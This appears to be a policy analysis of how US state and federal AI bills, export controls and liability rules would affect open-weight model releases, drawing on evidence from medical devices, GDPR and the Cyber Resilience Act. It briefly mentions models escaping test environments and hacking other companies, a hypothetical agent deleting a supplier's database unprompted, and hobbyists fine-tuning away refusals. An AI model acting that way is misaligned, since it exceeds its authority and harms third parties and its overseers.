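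Andreessen Horowitz argued that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the bill's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for fine-tuning. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuned versions of models the bill already covered, and it did not yet cover any.

Opponents worried more about the next generation of models, with good reason. If Meta had kept increasing its training compute at the usual rate of fivefold a year, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months. Instead, open developers became more efficient, and none of their leading models is known to have reached the threshold. Even if the state agency had lowered the compute threshold in 2027, the $100 million cost test would have remained, and pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have cost less than $10 million at 2024 prices.

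The version of the bill that the state senate passed in May 2024 would have covered far more models, because it also applied to any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking would probably have qualified by late 2025, since it outscored Grok 3, which was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million requirement after critics objected. For open-weight developers, these two changes probably mattered more than the changes to shutdown and fine-tuning, because their models were no longer covered at all.

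### The veto and the laws that followed

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He did not mention open models.

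The efficient open models of 2025 and 2026 have supported Newsom's point that smaller models may be as dangerous as large ones. But a law that covered smaller models would apply to many open ones, and could deter more releases than SB 1047. Regulating models by where they are used would shift duties to the companies that use them, because an open-weight developer can't know where people will run its model.

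Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on new rules. The website California Compute credits their report with directly shaping SB 53, which California adopted a year after the veto. Despite Newsom's objection, SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but it replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test. It also kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, along with whistleblower protections.

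SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audit, fines based on training cost, and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York also dropped a similar ban, and Illinois later brought back the audit. Without the release ban, California's attorney general can't use SB 53 to sue a developer simply because a modified copy of its model is dangerous.

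## Approval before release in the United States in 2026

No American statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would give the federal government explicit power to block releases. All the models that officials are publicly known to have restricted so far were closed. The same measures would affect an open-weight developer differently, because officials can stop the publication of a model's weights only before someone first downloads them.

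### From voluntary review to withdrawal

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that the order envisaged giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

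On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in the world because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. According to the October Lawfare analysis, the models returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It calls the result a licensing system in practice.

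Developers can't easily plan around this system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders don't know which results would lead officials to object. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

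American companies have continued to publish weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, four months after the order. But that release is weak evidence of how officials would treat a stronger open model. In December the best American open model was still 177 days behind the closed frontier, so officials may have seen only capabilities in Muse Spark Open that closed models had already offered for months.

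### What export controls can do to public weights

It is debatable whether a company exports anything when its American servers answer a foreigner's question, because the weights stay on the servers. A foreigner who downloads an open model does receive the weights, but American export rules have long excluded most software and technology that is already public. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights also exempted open models, covering only closed ones trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. To stop an open release, the Commerce Department would probably have to argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to a model until its weights are public.

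If that argument succeeded, a licence requirement for all foreign persons, like the one in the letter to Anthropic, would stop an open release completely. Anthropic could at least have tried to serve only customers who proved they were American, but a developer that posts a file for anyone to download can't keep foreigners out.

The same letter would have much less effect after a model's weights were published. People download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. At that rate, they would make nearly two million copies in 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were unavailable. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

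Computing hardware is one possible point of control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, though they can rent it or pay a company that runs the model. The government could require American hosting companies to check their customers and could restrict chip exports to foreign hosting companies. These controls would be much less effective against models small enough to run on a home computer, including those distilled from larger models.

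### Proposals to limit Chinese models

Masnick (2026), who opposes restrictions on open-weight models, wrote in July that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting them. He described the arguments against Chinese AI as nearly identical to those for banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

Export controls don't fit this purpose, because they govern what leaves the country and a Chinese model enters it. The Commerce Department has a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That power rests on an emergency law that exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 to block the first attempts to ban TikTok. A Chinese developer or its American users could argue that published weights are also informational materials.

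Congress could avoid the problem by passing a specific law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law because of the government's interest in preventing China from collecting data on Americans. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot on a Chinese server, but much less to downloaded weights, because a hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines does not have to send anything to Moonshot. The government would have to justify a law on weights by citing another danger, such as hidden behaviour in the model or its usefulness for hacking.

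A ban could make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the files, and it could stop American cloud companies from offering the models. Most businesses would obey, while criminals could use a foreign copy. The ban would therefore take capable hacking models away from defenders more reliably than from attackers.

Restricting only Chinese open models might encourage American companies to release their own. Many users chose gpt-oss when it became available, and an American developer would gain more users from an open release if it didn't have to compete with free Chinese models at home. A rule that limited all open models would discourage American developers from releasing them and leave Chinese developers free to supply the rest of the world.

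### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with three other House members. LegiScan listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since issued a revised version, and Hashim and colleagues report that she is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally signed on to it.

The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as in the state laws. No leading open-weight model is known to have reached it. Muse Spark Open would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to do so, twelve times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to models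 trained with less compute that turned out to be dangerous.

The bill has no exemption for open weights. As in California's law, deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying. The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, explains that every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A company that launched a model through its API and published the weights two weeks later would therefore probably need two reports. The second would have to cover what people could do with the downloaded weights.

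Like the California and New York laws, the bill leaves it unclear whether someone who fine-tunes another developer's model must count the original training. If they must, even a hobbyist who posts a cheaply fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have to produce a transparency report.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. A developer that published weights without a report and took 90 days to produce one could owe up to $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

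Larger developers would have further duties. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. These duties would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualified, whichever was later. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need an assessment by a private organisation licensed by the government to verify safety.

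The verifier would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't limit benefits to the developer's own income, so the gains to researchers and businesses that download the weights for free would count. But the test wouldn't compare one form of release with another. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth 100 and an expected catastrophic loss of 60, while offering it through an API would bring benefits worth 90 and an expected loss of 10. The open release would pass, even though its net benefit to the public would be 40, compared with 80 for the API release.

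Verifiers may demand more than this standard requires. The government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved had inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. Nobody can correct a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded, so a verifier has good reason to demand more evidence before approving an open release.

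The July bill would also have overridden California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The bill would not have overridden general law, so people harmed by an altered model could probably still have sued for negligence. The revised version does not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three December bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models.

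### Licences and government testers

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a December 3 press release. The bill would require approval before the release of any advanced AI model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the testing.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, on December 2. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues at Transformer, a publication that favours strong AI regulation, consider it the strongest of the three bills.

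| Bill | Who tests | Federal power over releases | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve advanced models before release | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Can block a release; emergency orders to halt a model | Developers liable for models' unintended actions |

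These powers go much further than SB 1047 would have, since that bill left the initial judgment to the developer. They would also make open releases harder to approve than closed ones, even if the law treated both alike. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 10 a month for a year, but has a one-in-four chance of a flaw that causes harm of 50 a month and becomes apparent after the first month. If the model is closed, the regulator can withdraw it at that point:

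closed: 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × (10 − 50) = 80

open: 120 − 0.25 × 600 = −30

The regulator would approve the API but block publication of the weights. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the open release would be worth 90 and the closed one 112, so both would be beneficial. The example assumes that withdrawing a closed model ends the harm and that attackers have no substitute. If they could download an equally dangerous Chinese model, blocking publication would prevent much less harm.

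Approval also takes time, perhaps more than six weeks, as AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro did. SAFE proposes that evaluators work inside the company. They could start earlier because they would see a model before its developer used it internally, possibly long before it was ready to publish.

SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, developers will have published open models that can hack as well as today's best closed ones well before the routine tests begin. Until then, the Secretary could issue an emergency order requiring a company to switch off a closed model or postpone an open release.

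Another SAFE provision would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities or the resources it uses to develop them. If the limits applied mainly to closed American developers, open models from other countries would catch up sooner, even if they improved no faster than they do now.

The debate has moved on from two earlier proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that included a duty of care, a power to block releases and a provision overriding state AI laws. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous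 release harder to prevent than under existing law.

The December bills defer to the states, which matters more to open-weight developers than to closed ones. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Because people in every state can download published weights, an open-weight developer may have to satisfy the strictest state's law before it publishes anywhere.

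None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one.

### Would the SAFE draft end open releases?

Critics argue that the SAFE draft would make the original publisher liable for versions that other people fine-tune later, and that companies would therefore stop publishing weights. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft as holding developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". Whether the critics are right depends on what counts as unintended and whether a modified copy is still the developer's model.

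In the attack on the hospital group, a criminal used a copy whose refusals a hobbyist had removed. If an action is unintended when the person directing the model did not want it, the provision doesn't cover this attack, because the criminal wanted it. It would cover an AI agent that broke into another company's system while trying to finish a harmless task. Jacobs seems to have such cases in mind. When she announced the outline, she complained of companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

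If "unintended" instead means unwanted by the developer, the provision would cover almost every misuse of an open model, and developers would be liable for crimes they could neither see nor stop. This reading would justify much of the critics' alarm, but it fits poorly with a rule about actions that models take rather than crimes people commit with them.

Modified copies are a problem even on the narrower reading. Suppose a logistics company fine-tunes an open model on its shipping records, and the resulting agent deletes a supplier's database without being told to. Either the original training or the fine-tuning may have caused this, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. A rule that made the first developer pay in every such case would make it liable for the mistakes of anyone who modified its model. But if any modification ended its responsibility, the developer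 would escape liability for defects it had built in as soon as someone spent a few dollars on fine-tuning.

A court or legislature could avoid both results by asking whether the unmodified model would have done the same thing under the same conditions. This is unusually easy to test with open weights, because both sides can run the original model. The developer would then be liable for defects in the model it released, and the logistics company for those it introduced. The developer would still face more liability than under a negligence rule, where a careful developer pays nothing.

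Some open releases would continue on either reading, despite the prediction that they would end. Developers could keep publishing models too small for the law to cover. Chinese developers and start-ups with few assets would have less to fear from American lawsuits. Liability for modified copies would most discourage companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon, which have much to lose and can earn money from closed models instead. They would probably keep their strongest models closed and continue to publish smaller ones, as Google already does.

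### The open letter and its critics

More than 250 organisations signed an open letter in 2026 defending open weights. Masnick reports that Nvidia organised it in response to restrictions the administration was considering. OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed within days, after their absence attracted attention. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because everyone who runs one needs chips. The late signatures are weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google want, since both keep their best models closed and risked little by signing.

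Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports testing highly capable models, open or closed. Anthropic says it doesn't want to ban open weights, but Masnick argues that its proposals would ban what makes them useful.

People disagree about whether open and closed models should face the same tests partly because the same test can have different results for each. A model would get the same score in either form on a test that measured only hacking ability. If the test also measured whether safeguards could withstand an attacker, closed models would do better, because nobody has built safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning of published weights. Requiring the same test for both could therefore block many more open releases. Supporters of common testing can answer that the result reflects a real difference in danger, and that an exemption for open models would exclude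 from testing the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

The Manhattan Institute instead proposes an antitrust safe harbour as a reward for laboratories that publish independently evaluated models. This safe harbour is compatible with compulsory testing, and one evaluation could serve both purposes. But it would not protect developers from lawsuits over modified copies, so it would do little for a company that feared liability more than competition.

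### Free speech and licences to publish

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. American courts have considered whether this protection covers computer code, mainly in cases about encryption. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, to get an export licence before he could publish an encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for adequate review by a court. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

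Opponents of licensing can compare an open-weight developer to Bernstein, because researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a licence would let officials decide which research the public may see. The comparison is imperfect because people can read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers, useful mainly when a computer runs them. The 1999 panel said its decision did not cover all software. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

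A court that followed the DVD case would probably be more willing to uphold a licence requirement that depended on a model's measured hacking or weapons ability than one that covered all open weights. It would also consider the procedure, so a short deadline and a quick appeal would help any of the three bills survive a challenge. Jacobs' office promises due process under SAFE. Disclosure rules raise a separate objection, that the government is forcing companies to speak. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a court could strike down the July FRONTIER Act's transparency duties on this ground in an industry lawsuit and leave its override of state laws in place.

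If courts protected published weights but not access to a company's servers, a licensing law would require Anthropic to get a license to offer a model that Meta could publish without one. The law would then give developers a reason to publish their weights.

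## Evidence from liability and approval rules in other industries

Economists have measured how liability and approval rules affected medical devices and phone apps. Some of the companies involved were in a position much like that of an open-weight developer. In the closest case, lawsuits over jaw implants led chemical companies to stop supplying implant makers in the 1990s, and implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. In other cases, greater liability has encouraged research or made products safer.

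### Suing the supplier

DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break apart inside patients, and 1,605 patients and spouses sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (2019), Galasso and Luo report that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and that DuPont earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

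DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required customers to cover the suppliers' legal costs and prove they had enough insurance to do so.

Galasso and Luo counted patents from 1985 to 1995 in about 2,700 narrow categories of medical device, and compared implant categories with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, the average non-implant category had 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had previously had 0.52 fewer, so without the lawsuits one would have expected 1.54. The actual figure was about 0.98:

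(1.54 − 0.98) / 1.54 ≈ 36%

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests the loss of suppliers mattered, since patients' fear of implants would have affected both American and foreign companies. Implant patents fell less at the six largest patent holders than at other companies. Patents on the polymers did not decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

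In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring the suppliers back. It protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants, as long as they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant and what they supply is not defective. These companies can ask a court to dismiss a case early, before legal costs build up. Four or five years later, American implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices. Galasso and Luo consider this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also looked for new suppliers and offered them better insurance.

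Like DuPont, an open-weight developer supplies a general-purpose input to companies it can't supervise, may be the only party able to pay damages, and captures little of the value that others create with its product. It might also win in court, especially if someone else modified the model. But DuPont won its trials and still left the market, because defending itself cost far more than its sales there.

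The 36% figure is nevertheless a poor guide to what would happen in AI. American implant makers struggled to replace their suppliers, whereas a start-up that loses access to Meta's next open model can download one from China's Moonshot. The start-up can also keep using earlier open models, while implant makers needed a continuing supply of polymer. Liability for American developers might therefore reduce downstream innovation less than it did in implants, and mainly shift that innovation onto foreign models.

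The effect on publication itself could be stronger. DuPont could refuse to supply implant makers and keep selling to the car industry. An open-weight developer can't block a few dangerous users from a public file, so it would have to withhold the weights from everyone to avoid the risk. Like DuPont, it could continue its research and sell in a safer market, by offering the model through an API.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't fully account for the injuries that some of those implants might have caused. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm avoided could far exceed the benefits lost. A law modelled on the 1998 Act would also have to define a defective model. DuPont sold an ordinary industrial material that Vitek chose to use in jaw implants, whereas an AI developer creates its model's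 dangerous abilities.

### When liability encourages research

Before the implant study, most evidence linked greater liability to more innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. That is only a correlation, but Galasso and Luo's 2017 work found that patents on medical devices declined after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who are less worried about lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment, which makes inventing it less profitable.

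Lawsuits can also delay products without reducing research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo find that when patients sued over a type of device, the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the companies' patenting did not slow.

Whether liability improves a product or removes it from the market probably depends on whether the defendant can make it safer. DuPont could do little to improve the safety of an implant that Vitek had designed. An open-weight developer can filter hazardous biology out of its training data, so liability for biological misuse might lead it to publish a safer model. Filtering has not been proven to prevent misuse for hacking, so a developer worried about that risk may have no better option than to keep its weights private.

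### Approval costs and safety

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and full approval before sale. Class II devices usually get a lighter review in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Class I devices generally need no review before sale. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average cost of the process was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

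*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA moved whole types of medical device, such as soft contact lenses, into a lower regulatory class. It compares each type with similar types that stayed in their class.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rose by at least 140% | Rose by 62%, but not significantly in the preferred comparison |
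| New companies | Rose by 600%, measured by FDA submissions | Rose by 72%, measured by patents |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | Little change | Fell by 32% |
| Safety | No consistent change; possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%; deaths probably fell too |

The 600% increase was from a low base, an average of one new company per device type every ten years. It still shows that approval costs kept companies out, especially inexperienced ones. After a move from Class III to Class II, companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. The safety results for these reclassified devices are uncertain because they cover only 12 device types. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* describes the safety results in an earlier version of the study as mixed and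 somewhat noisy.

Medical devices became safer after the FDA moved them to Class I and stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this largely to liability, because manufacturers lost a defence in court that FDA clearance had given them. The improvement came mainly from large companies, which had more to lose in a lawsuit. This fits Shavell's theory that companies with few assets take too little care. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety didn't change detectably.

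These results only weakly support replacing AI safety tests with liability. The FDA moved devices to a lighter class when it already considered them relatively safe. Rogers estimates that a lighter class made new types of device less safe. It made devices safer only once their type had existed for about 30 years, for moves from Class III to Class II, or 63 years, for moves from Class II to Class I. Large language models have existed for less than ten years. Patients can usually trace an injury to a device, and device failures don't threaten harm on the scale that governments fear from AI.

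The results on entry are more relevant to open weights, since an approval rule for AI would probably also favour companies with experience dealing with regulators. But the FDA's requirements cost far more to meet than those of any current AI law. The $75 million average cost for Class III is about 18 times the estimated cost of the final training run for gpt-oss-120b. Class II review also delayed products by ten months on average. A delay that long would have increased Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind closed models at release from 64 days to about a year.

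Medical device approval also keeps out foreign rivals that skip it, since a hospital can't legally buy an unapproved pacemaker. An AI approval rule would not protect American developers from foreign open models unless the government also blocked those models.

### The EU's privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applies to apps that handle Europeans' personal data, wherever the apps come from. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concludes that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

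The first of these figures is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had removed old apps all along, and its store had no similar drop, although the same law applied there.

The fall in new apps is more convincing because Janßen and colleagues also found it in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain it. New apps fell from about 200,000 a quarter to half that number in both stores. But the study has no comparison group unaffected by the law, so another industry-wide change could have contributed.

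Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The researchers could not reach developers who had left the business, so the survey may understate the effect. It is still more direct evidence of deterrence than anything available for AI, because developers reported holding back products they had finished.

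The loss to users depends on whether developers can predict which products will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers could not predict this well. If they could, the extra cost would mostly have eliminated apps that few people wanted. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the law would reduce the value users get from apps by about a third, not counting the benefits of better privacy.

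Small fine-tuned models resemble apps in that many people make them cheaply and nobody knows which will prove useful. Frontier models differ because a developer can partly predict their performance before training and will rarely abandon a valuable one over a modest compliance cost. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the largest models, whereas the GDPR also applied to small app developers. Since published weights stay in circulation, a new AI rule would mainly affect which models appear in the future.

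### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats open source

Open-source software is the closest match to open weights in one respect, because anyone can copy it for free. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Critics of the original 2022 draft warned that it could deter developers from releasing their work, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act*. The main dispute was over what counted as commercial activity, because the Act applies only to software supplied commercially. Under a broad definition, a small project that earned a little money could have had the same duties as a large manufacturer.

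Bursell (2025) writes in *OSS and the CRA* that about two years of lobbying led the EU to recognise the role of open source in the law. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, an essay critical of the draft, now opens with a note that the agreed text appears to have substantially addressed its concerns. Because legislators changed the first draft, as they did with SB 1047, the predictions about it were never tested.

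The final Act exempts individual contributors and projects that earn no money. It also creates a category of "open-source software stewards" for organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires them to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of flaws. According to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), stewards can't be fined for any breach.

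The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) puts most of the burden on manufacturers, including companies that build open-source components into their own products. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains that the manufacturer is still responsible if the flaw is in an open-source component, though it may ask the project for help. In the implant cases, by contrast, patients pursued the supplier because the manufacturer had gone bankrupt.

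The rules are less clear for a company that gives away one version of its software and sells another. The English text of the Act defines a steward as an organisation "other than a manufacturer", which seems to prevent a company from being both. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance that allows such a company to be the manufacturer of the paid version and the steward of the free one, but Fermigier notes that the guidance isn't binding. An AI company that publishes weights and sells API access could face a similar question, as it does under the Product Liability Directive. It might not qualify for the lighter regime at all, since the Act requires openly shared source code, which open-weight releases often lack.

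Early evidence on the Act concerns preparation more than releases. In June 2026, Muncaster reported in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* that, according to an OpenSSF warning, 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's compliance deadline and unready for it. A law can hardly deter people who have not heard of it, so steady output from these projects would not show that the Act is harmless. Official sources also leave room for confusion about when stewards' duties begin. OpenSSF says December 2027, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes stewards' reporting duty in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) alongside the one manufacturers already have, without giving a separate date.

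Two days after reporting began, Fermigier found that manufacturers had to type their reports into about twenty fields by hand and that the EU had not yet published the technical standards for complying with the Act. It was also unclear who would pay open-source maintainers for the extra work. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027, so its main effect on what people publish may come later.

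The Act's approach works best for flaws that someone can repair. When a project fixes a security flaw, its users normally want the new version, and manufacturers have a legal reason to install it. A criminal has no reason to replace a capable hacking model with a safer one. Making downstream companies responsible could therefore improve products built on open models, but it would do little about deliberate misuse of the weights.
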